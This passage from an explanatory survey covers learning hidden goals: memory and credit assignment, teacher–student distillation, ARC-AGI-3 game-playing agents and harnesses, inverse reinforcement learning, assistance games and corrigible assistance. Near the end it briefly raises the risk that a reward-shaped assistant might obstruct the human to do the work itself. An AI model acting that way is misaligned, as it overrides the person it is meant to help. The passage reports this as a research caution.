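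In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) used two versions of the T-maze to separate memory from long-term credit assignment. In the passive version, the agent sees the signal at the start without doing anything, so the difficulty is remembering it. In the active version, the agent must first find the signal, which brings no reward until it reaches the end of the corridor. Transformers could use observations from up to 1,500 steps earlier, further back than recurrent networks could, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment.

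This distinction matters for agents that need to ask questions, because asking can lower reward immediately and raise it only much later. A better memory helps the agent use an answer once it has one, but memory alone is not enough for the agent to learn to ask.

### Building a belief into the network

Tan and Xu point out that a recurrent network's memory is hard to interpret as a belief. If an agent that relies on one performs badly, its designers can't easily tell whether it inferred the wrong state or inferred the right one and chose a bad action. Some recent agents therefore contain an explicit belief.

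Tan and Xu's algorithm tracks its belief with a particle filter and learns the model it plans with. They divide the agent's loss of reward into four parts, which come from errors in the model, too few particles, too few simulations and too little planning over beliefs, so a designer can see what to improve. But their guarantee assumes that the hidden state keeps changing in a way that lets early errors fade, and a goal that stays fixed for the whole episode does not meet that assumption.

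An option that takes less computation is to keep a recurrent network but have it output both an estimate and a measure of uncertainty. Xiao tested this in the small guessing task with noisy readings. At the noise levels used in training, the agent with explicit uncertainty averaged 0.919 points and an ordinary agent with memory averaged 0.924. When the readings were noisier than in training, the agent with explicit uncertainty averaged 0.650 and the ordinary agent 0.643. Both differences are within the experiment's margin of error, so they show at most that explicit uncertainty does no harm in this task.

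### Learning from a teacher that sees the hidden state

Many agents train in simulators, which contain the true state. Privileged information is information about the hidden state that is available during training but not after deployment. The most common way to use it, called distillation, is to train a teacher that sees the hidden state, then train a student to imitate the teacher from ordinary observations.

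Rapid motor adaptation, a method that Kumar, Fu and colleagues published in 2021 for four-legged robots, is a well-known example. A robot walking over unfamiliar ground does not know how slippery it is, how much weight the robot is carrying or how strong its motors are at that moment. Training takes place in simulation and has two stages:

1. A network receives the true values of these quantities and compresses them into a short code. A walking policy receives the code along with the robot's visible state, and both networks learn together by reinforcement learning.
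2. Another network learns to estimate the code from the robot's states and actions over the last half-second. The simulator supplies the right answer each time, so this is ordinary supervised learning.

The student here learns to imitate the teacher's description of the environment, called the code, instead of its actions. On the real robot, the student's estimate replaces the true code. The method works because walking produces the necessary evidence, so the robot doesn't have to make special movements to get it. For example, if the robot pushes off and moves less than it should, the ground may be slippery or the load heavy.

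Privileged information can greatly reduce the experience that an agent needs. If the simulator shows whether the combination lock is in the good or the bad state, the agent can find the six-digit code in at most 55 episodes and then open the lock without seeing anything. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general proof of this benefit for environments in which the last L observations and actions determine the state. The number of episodes needed to learn in these environments can grow exponentially in L, but privileged information makes it polynomial.

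### What a student can't learn by imitation

A teacher that can see the hidden information never has to gather it, so it never shows the student how. Suppose the new employee from the earlier example learns by imitating a colleague who always knows which report the boss wants. The colleague writes the right report at once, which is the short one in half of the training cases and the thorough one in the other half. The employee can't tell these cases apart, so the best she can do by imitation is choose a report at random. That has an expected value of −5, compared with 5.29 if she asked for hints.

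More training does not fix this, nor do her colleague's corrections. He knows the answer, so whenever she is unsure, he tells her which report to write and never tells her to ask. The mistake resembles that of QMDP, a planning shortcut that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step.

Imitation can go wrong even when hints don't reduce the reward. After one hint for "thorough", the employee believes with probability 0.8 that the thorough report is wanted, and her colleague writes it in 80% of such cases. If she copies these proportions, her expected reward is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−14) = 0.4, whereas always writing the thorough report would give her 4. An agent that learns from its own rewards would discover this, but a student trained only to match the teacher's behaviour gets no feedback about reward.

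Some methods use privileged information without imitating a teacher. In asymmetric actor-critic training, the network that estimates future rewards receives the hidden state, while the network that chooses actions receives only the observations. The agent still learns from rewards, so it can learn that asking for information increases them. Song and colleagues say such methods are necessary for tasks that require actions taken only to gather information, but that they need more computation than distillation.

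### When imitation beats direct reinforcement learning

Many tasks do not require the agent to seek information. For these tasks, Song and colleagues compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning. In their theoretical model, each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading with probability δ. They found that the two methods depend on different properties.

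Direct reinforcement learning with frame stacking works well if a short window of frames gives nearly the same belief as the full history. The agent can still be unsure of the state, provided the full history would leave it about as unsure. Song and colleagues bound the error from using only the last L frames when a fraction δ of observations is misleading. They prove that, for δ below 1/8, each extra frame multiplies this bound by √(8δ). If 2% of observations are misleading, each extra frame cuts the bound by 60%.

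Distillation needs more than this, because the student has to work out what the teacher sees. Whether it can depends on how predictable the environment is. If taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, evidence accumulates, and the student soon knows the state almost exactly. Its total loss from uncertainty is then proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts.

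If transitions are random, new uncertainty can appear at every step. In the extreme case, the environment draws a completely new state each time, so earlier observations are useless and a longer memory does not help. A student that misjudges the state 2% of the time will then differ from its teacher at least once in 64% of 50-step episodes. An agent trained directly can't see the state either, but it learns the best response to its uncertainty instead of trying to match a teacher that can see the state.

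Song and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The teacher saw the exact state of the body, and the student usually saw the last three camera images. They compared two kinds of imitation. In behaviour cloning, the student learns from recordings of the teacher. In DAgger, the student acts and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation, so the student also learns to recover from its mistakes.

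With predictable physics, DAgger reached the best performance on all three bodies and took less computing time than direct reinforcement learning, even including the time to train the teacher. Behaviour cloning did about as well on the walker but worse on the dog and the humanoid. Its losses also grew more with episode length.

Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motors. Consistent with the theory, direct reinforcement learning gained on DAgger as the noise increased and overtook it at the higher noise levels. Extra frames sometimes helped the directly trained agent but not the student, which also fits the theory.

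When the student's motors had a noise level of 0.2, teachers trained with more noise than this produced better students than teachers trained at the same level. The improvement was large for the humanoid and small for the dog. This is probably because a teacher used to noisy motors acts similarly in similar states, so a student that slightly misjudges the state still does roughly the right thing. The advantage disappeared when the physics was predictable.

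The theory explains the effect of noise better than it explains the differences between tasks. Song and colleagues estimated that, of the three tasks, a short window loses the most on the dog, yet direct reinforcement learning came closest to the best performance there. The noise in these experiments was also artificial. For robots whose ordinary movements reveal most of what they need to know, the results favour distillation when the physics is predictable and direct reinforcement learning when it is not. Song and colleagues did not test tasks in which the agent has to seek information, which they call an important open problem.

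## Can AI agents discover a goal that nobody has stated?

Most of the trained agents described so far received rewards that defined their task, or copied a teacher that already knew the task. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests agents without such help. They have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In spring 2026, leading language models scored below 1%. By the end of the year, several scored close to 100%, but only when the software around them preserved their reasoning from one move to the next.

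### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the agent sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells at each turn, each cell in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five unlabelled keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts. The foundation tells a language model only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

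The designers also left out cultural clues, such as letters, numbers, pictures of keys, or green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that some objects pursue their own goals.

In one public game, called ft09, a player might go through these steps:

1. The grid shows cards made of coloured tiles, with a symbol in the middle of each card. The player clicks on a tile, and it changes colour.
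2. Another click changes the tile back. The player now knows a rule of the game, but not why anyone would want to change a tile's colour.
3. The player guesses that the symbol shows which colours the tiles around it should have.
4. The player clicks until the tiles match the symbol. The level ends, so the guess was right.

Each game has at least six levels. Random play sometimes wins the first level, and later levels combine its rules with new ones. The rules and the win condition are both hidden parameters, and the agent is rewarded only for completing a level.

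### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number that people needed when they first played the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent that completes the level in a actions scores

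(h / a)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 would score 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops language models at five times the baseline to save money. An agent can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the second counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. In a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first five can score at most 15/21, or 71%.

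The agent can think without penalty, but every action counts, including those it takes only to find out what a button does. It therefore has to decide whether what it might learn is worth another action, like the employee who asks her boss for hints.

A typical person scores below 100%, because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level and squaring the ratio penalises slow players heavily. OpenAI estimated from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

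### From below 1% to nearly 100%

ARC Prize divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier, so scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table gives scores on the semi-private set.

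| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

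The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The December rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. Faisal does not name the test set, but it is probably the semi-private one, since ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *Results* page supports the two Provider Adapter scores, 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon. It also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, which was probably the Provider Adapter too. Faisal's report is the only source for the December standard-harness scores.

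Faisal also reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. All the winning entries can run offline, so reaching that score does not require a model available only over the internet.

### How the early models failed

In spring 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

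The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not how it could help. By its fourth move in a game called cd82, Opus had identified a key that rotated a container, and by its sixth, another that poured paint. It never combined the two actions to reproduce the pattern shown in the corner.

Models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. In ls20, the player has to match a symbol to a target. GPT-5.5 mistook it for Breakout and wasted moves testing rules that the game did not have.

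A model could also complete a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level could be cleared by acting on that belief, and Opus did so in 37 actions. On the next level, which required pushing shapes into place, Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle too early on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but did not commit to it. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 recognised that objects moved as mirror images, but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

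### What the agent remembers between moves

OpenAI's July 2026 test suggests that the official harness caused part of the problem. Its researchers reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

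Each morning, an employee in this position would still have the emails she had sent, but would have forgotten why she wrote them and which explanations she had already ruled out. She could in principle work this out again from the emails, but she would have to do so every day and might reach a different conclusion each time.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products: retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It still scored well below the human baseline, so memory problems did not explain the whole gap.

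According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its approach by arguing that identical settings make comparisons between companies fair. It has since added the Provider Adapter and now reports both scores.

GPT-6 Astra's results show the effect of memory more clearly, because ARC Prize ran the same model at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even when the model did no private reasoning. Astra could therefore work out nearly every game, but often lost track of its conclusions when it had to rely on its own notes.

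This could explain why Astra, with the standard harness, scored higher with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). A model that can't reason privately may do more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The standard harness tests whether a model can decide what to write down, which is a useful skill. But human players kept their thoughts between moves, so the Provider Adapter is a fairer test of whether models can discover an unstated goal. Better memory does not explain all of the year's progress. Claude Opus 5 scored about four times as high as the previous record holder on the standard harness, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize credited this to stronger logical reasoning.

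### Writing the rules as a program

Another way to preserve what an agent has learned is to have it write the game's rules as a computer program. Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Twin*, built a harness that requires this. The program has two parts. One predicts the next grid from the current grid and an action, and the other decides whether a grid counts as a win. At the start, the program predicts that nothing ever changes and that no grid is a win. The harness then repeats four steps:

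1. It records every real move as a grid, an action and the grid that followed.
2. It runs the program on all the recorded moves. If a single cell is wrong, the harness blocks further moves until the agent has corrected the program.
3. It searches inside the program for the shortest sequence of actions that leads to a win.
4. It carries out that sequence one action at a time, and stops as soon as the real grid differs from the predicted one.

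Moves inside the program do not count towards the score, so the agent can try thousands of them. Twin scored 93.3% on the public set with GPT-5.6 Sol and completed 23 of the 25 games. The same model scored 61.1% in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding software. Skoutnev and colleagues also compare Twin with the model's 7.8% on the standard harness, but that score comes from the semi-private set. OpenAI reported 13.3% on the public set with that harness.

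*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop but lets the agent decide when to check its program and how to search it. On the public set, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in its ordinary coding software. With Schema, it scored 99.2% and completed all 25 games.

Zeng and colleagues tested the system's parts by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the agent described the rules in prose instead of code, and to 62.3% when it could not check its program against past moves. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the agent did not stop after a wrong prediction. In one level of ls20, that agent assumed it could refuel at the same station twice. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, then ran out of energy at a station it had already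 used.

Schema's programs can also track things that are not on the screen. Twin's program takes only the current grid as input, so it cannot represent a quantity that the grid never shows. Twin's worst result was on sc25, whose fourth level has a hidden countdown. Twin used 647 of its 701 actions in that game on this level and scored 32.7% overall, less than the 44.8% the same model scored in Codex.

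These systems show that models from summer 2026 could infer most of the hidden rules and goals if a harness organised their work. Newer models seem to need less help. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games without a harness that made it write programs, although its notes often looked like code.

### Why goals are harder to confirm than rules

An agent can test its theory of the rules with every action by comparing the result with its prediction, but it gets positive evidence for its theory of the goal only when it wins a level. In Twin's runs on the public games, the program made about 11,000 predictions about the next grid, but only 179 levels ended in a win, or one for every 62 predictions.

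Suppose a level has eight tiles, each in one of two colours, and clicking a tile changes its colour. The agent can learn this rule in a few clicks, and every further click tests it again. But if any of the 256 possible colour arrangements could be the winning one, each arrangement that does not end the level rules out only itself, as with the combination lock. An agent that tries them all in turn needs 128 clicks on average. If people needed 10 clicks, ARC Prize would stop the agent after 50, which would give it only about a 20% chance of finding the goal.

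An agent that guesses that the tiles should match a nearby symbol needs at most eight clicks. Most of the agent's information about the goal therefore has to come from its prior over what game designers tend to count as winning.

Twin handles goals by proposing and testing them. When its program explains all past moves but contains no route to a win, the harness looks for reachable grids that seem like progress, for instance because a colour has disappeared. The agent then writes a goal that such a grid would meet. The harness rejects the goal at once if any grid the agent has already seen meets it, since none of those grids ended the level. Otherwise the agent tries to reach the grid, with three possible results:

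- The level ends, which confirms the guess.
- The agent reaches the grid and the level continues, so the harness rules that grid out for good.
- The game departs from the program's predictions on the way. This shows that the rules are wrong, but reveals nothing about the goal.

Twin's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed, or 87%. This overstates how well the agent can guess a goal from nothing, because the levels come from only 25 games. On at least 154 of the completed levels, it had already won an earlier level of the same game and had a confirmed goal to start from. The figure also leaves out the four levels Twin never completed. In sp80, one of the two games it did not finish, its program predicted 92.3% of moves correctly, but it never found the goal of the sixth level.

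Even a win does not fully settle what the goal is, because many descriptions may fit the winning grid. "All tiles match the symbol" and "at least five tiles are red" could both be true of it, and the agent would need a later level with a different layout to tell them apart. Opus had the same problem in ka59, where its win seemed to confirm a false theory.

A program that fits every past move can also be wrong about new ones. Twin's programs predicted 95% of moves correctly when the agent had made the same move from the same grid before, but only 79% when it had not. The agent discovers these mistakes as soon as it moves, but it may take many actions toward a wrong goal before discovering that the goal is wrong.

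### How people discover the goal

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked 64 people to think aloud as they played the public games. The researchers compared 144 successful runs with public records of language models, including 119 successful runs in which a model used Schema or one of two similar harnesses.

People also rely on prior knowledge. One player of tu93, a maze game, identified a green square as the goal and headed for it without ever having reached it before. Players compared a game with something familiar in 26% of their runs, and the models did so in 22%. A player of bp35 took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it did not work. GPT-5.5's mistake in ls20 was letting an analogy guide its actions for too long, rather than using one at all.

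Humans and models differed most clearly in how precisely they described what they had learned. In half of the human runs, but only 14% of the model runs, the player gave at least one rough description, such as saying that an enemy "follows" them without saying how far behind. One model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as a list of five row numbers. A rough idea is often enough to plan with, though. The player who noticed that an enemy was following them planned to lead it on a detour.

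People were also more likely than models to explore without a specific theory in mind, though both often tested theories they already had. People corrected their mistakes about the rules in 11 of 15 cases, and models did so in 451 of 593. The human figure is uncertain because players rarely state their beliefs in as much detail as a model's written record contains. All of these runs succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often a wrong belief leads to failure.

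### What the games leave out

The games are small, and Twin depends on the released versions being deterministic, which means that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If each move worked only 90% of the time, as in the example of the robot in four squares, a program that always predicted the more likely result would have only about a 0.5% chance of matching 50 recorded moves in a row. Twin's harness would therefore almost always block the next move, even if the program had the rules right. An agent in such an environment has to reason with probabilities, and a single surprise is only weak evidence that its theory is wrong.

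Winning is also unmistakable, because the level ends. A wrong guess wastes a few moves or forces a restart, so an agent can test a goal by trying to achieve it. But an office employee who tested a guess about what her boss wants by sending a report to every client could not undo the result.

Most importantly, no person in these games holds the goal, so the agent has nobody to ask or watch, and the goal does not change because someone changes their mind. The designers also chose goals that people could discover and discarded games that too few testers solved, whereas nobody tests a boss's wishes this way before a new employee has to guess them.

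## How can an agent learn what a person wants by watching and working alongside them?

A person's choices give evidence of their goal, even if they never state it. An agent can treat each choice as an observation and update its belief about the goal. To do this, it needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given goal would behave.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

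Inverse reinforcement learning takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, reversing the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs) and assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. They intended it for teaching machines by demonstration and for finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

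Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything always fits, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour earns much more than the alternatives.

People also make mistakes. If an agent assumes that a person always acts optimally, a single mistake rules out the person's true goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes later methods that instead assume a noisy expert, who usually but not always picks the best action. One of them, a Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it as the person acts.

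### The noisy-choice model

The usual human model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value):

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

Here θ is the hidden goal, and Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in state s to a person with that goal. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always chooses the best action if β is very large.

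Suppose a boss picks a short draft over a long one. A draft is worth 1 to him if it is the length he wants and 0 if it isn't. If β is 2, a boss who wants short reports picks the short draft with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88, and a boss who wants long ones picks it with probability 0.12. An employee who starts at even odds should then believe with probability 0.88 that he wants short reports, and with probability 0.98 if he makes the same choice again.

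Each choice multiplies the odds by e^β, so if β is only 0.5, the same two choices move her belief to 0.62 and then 0.73, and she needs four choices to reach 0.88. The boss's hints in the earlier example were right 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 1.39.

Unlike those hints, a choice in this model is more informative when the person cares more about the outcome. If the matching draft were worth only 0.1 more to the boss than the other, one choice with β = 2 would move the employee's belief from 0.5 to just 0.55.

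The model also assumes that the person already knows what is good for them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found in simulations that an assistant can do more harm than good if it makes this assumption about someone who is still learning.

### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An agent that has inferred a person's reward should not simply adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

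Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, formalise the helper's problem as a hidden-goal MDP. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the person's goal. The model has these parts:

- a set of states S and a set of possible goals G
- the person's actions A and the assistant's actions A′, which usually include doing nothing
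- a transition function T and a reward function R, both of which may depend on the goal
- the person's policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state for each goal and need not be optimal
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal

A hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which only the person's goal is hidden. The goal stays fixed throughout an episode, the person and the assistant take turns, and the rewards are the person's. Each action the person takes is evidence about the goal.

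This restriction does not make the worst case any easier. Fern and colleagues prove that planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete even if the same action in the same state always has the same result. For ordinary POMDPs with deterministic dynamics, it is only NP-complete. The difference arises because the person's behaviour can be random even when the world is not. But in the hard cases used in the proof, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode ends, which is unusual in real assistance.

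Fern and colleagues therefore also study an easier version, in which the assistant offers a shortcut at every step. The person takes it if it suits their goal and otherwise carries on at no loss. The assistant does well with the simple rule of always offering the shortcut that the person is most likely to accept. On average, an assistant following this rule loses at most the entropy of the goal distribution in reward, compared with one that knows the goal.

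Suppose a computer user is looking for one of 1,024 equally likely folders, and only one path leads to each. The entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant makes at most 10 wrong offers on average, however deep the folders are, because each time the user turns down the most likely shortcut and goes elsewhere, at least half of the remaining probability disappears. Fern and colleagues tested their approach on real folder navigation, where it compared well with a system other researchers had designed for the same task.

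A helper can also choose actions that are useful under several goals. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a household assistant that works this way in simulated apartments. A neural network proposes a set of possible goals, and a planner predicts what the person would do next under each. When the person does something else, the assistant drops that prediction. It then scores each thing it could do by

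(chance that it is needed) × (time it would save the person)

and subtracts penalties for its own effort and for disturbing the home. For example, someone who has taken two forks from a cabinet probably also needs two plates, but may be laying either the dining table or the coffee table. If each is equally likely, putting the plates on the dining table has only a 50% chance of being right. The assistant hands the plates to the person instead, which helps in both cases. However, the score has no term for what the assistant might learn, so it gives the assistant no reason to ask which table.

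### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the human is a second player who can adapt to the assistant, whereas in a hidden-goal MDP the human is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. At each step, the human and the assistant see the state s and choose actions aᴴ and aᴿ. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), but only the human knows θ.

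If the human's policy πᴴ is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call it an assistance POMDP and credit the result to a 2020 paper by Shah and colleagues. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees only s. The human's choices become part of the transition function:

T(s′ | s, aᴿ, θ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) × P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)

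The sum runs over the human's possible actions. The expected reward is an average of the same kind. After seeing the human act, the assistant updates its belief by

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

This is the same calculation as in the draft example when πᴴ is the noisy-choice model. All the earlier results about POMDPs then apply, including those on the value of information and the difficulty of exact planning.

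Finding the best pair of policies is harder because, in general, two agents with different information may each have to reason about everything the other has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game avoids most of this reasoning because the goal is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. They reduce the game to a POMDP in which a single planner chooses for both players, and the assistant needs to remember only its belief about θ.

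However, the planner has to choose both an assistant action and a table of what the human would do under each goal. With 10 goals and 4 human actions, there are 4¹⁰ such tables, or about a million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. The method also works if the human isn't fully rational.

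### Why a person who is being watched may teach

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. But someone who knows that an assistant will learn from their behaviour has a reason to act differently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who wants paperclips and staples. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The robot knows that the two values add up to 1, but initially considers every value of a paperclip from 0 to 1 equally likely.

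If the person considers only their own two items, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that they prefer staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between about 0.446 and 0.554.

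Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with several rewarding areas. A demonstrator who only wanted reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A demonstrator who wanted to teach also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it assumed the demonstrator's choices were moderately noisy. If it assumed they were random, it learned nothing, and if it assumed they were perfect, too many goals were consistent with the same path.

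Teaching works only if both sides interpret it the same way. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies people who use their actions purely as a code to tell a robot what they have learned. This can work as well as any other method if the robot decodes the actions correctly, but it can do arbitrarily badly if the robot does not. For example, a boss may cover a new employee's draft in detailed edits to show her his style, and she may wrongly conclude that he is unhappy with her.

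### Correcting an assistant in one move

An assistant that ignores teaching may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth.

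Suppose the person wants shape A, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. A robot that uses plain inverse reinforcement learning reasons as follows:

1. Someone who wants A always places the third block at the side. Someone who wants B does so half the time, because either order works.
2. If the person places the block at the side, the probability of A rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33. The robot still thinks B is likelier and puts its block on top.
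3. If the person places the block on top, the robot is sure they want B and puts its block at the side.

Either way, the robot builds the wrong shape. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person who wants B might still start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac call this an inference ceiling. In this example, it stops the person from correcting the robot whenever the robot initially gives A a probability below 1/3.

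Their solution is a robot that assumes the person thinks about how it will respond. Someone who wants B would start on top, since that removes all doubt and the person loses nothing by doing it. A block at the side must therefore mean A, so the robot is certain after one move. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by giving it. Checking whether these conditions hold takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of possible action pairs.

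The benefit depends on the person knowing the convention. With the same initial belief of 0.2 that the person wants A, the plain robot completes the right shape 80% of the time, but never when the person wants A. The robot that expects teaching is right every time if the person teaches, but only 60% of the time if the person acts as if alone, because half of those who want B start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control over the outcome. That is true in this example, but only people who know how to use that control benefit. They have not tested the robot with real people, and their proof does not cover goals that share a signal.

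### Learning to cooperate with a guarantee

A person and an assistant who start without a convention may be able to learn one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably do so. In each round, the person sees a preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The assistant sees only that action, responds, and then sees their shared reward.

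Trying every pair of policies is impractical because, with 10 preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs. Coordination is also difficult because each player is trying to adapt to the other. To address this, the algorithms have the human change policy rarely and the assistant adapt quickly after each change.

Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised solution, which most researchers doubt. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the 63% mark shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code in advance, the average shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√T, and halving it takes 4 times as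 many.

The guarantee requires the human to follow the paper's algorithm too, which a real user would not do. It also assumes that the assistant's actions do not change the human's preferences and that the assistant sees a reward after every round.

### AssistanceZero: building a house without seeing the plan

Before 2025, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. Its grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A human and an assistant can both move, place blocks and break them, but only the human sees the plan of the house. They share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

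The assistant can help without knowing the whole plan. For example, if the human outlines a foundation, the assistant can dig it out. Other work, such as decoration, requires more specific information.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with the standard algorithm PPO and a recurrent network. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan, but without the plan, the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Its reward was very noisy because it depended partly on what the human did, and because a sensible guess could still turn out wrong. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tended to lose points.

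The researchers then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and encouraging it to place correct blocks. These changes helped slightly, but the researchers warn that the first could be dangerous, because an assistant might block the human to do the work itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Training repeats these steps:

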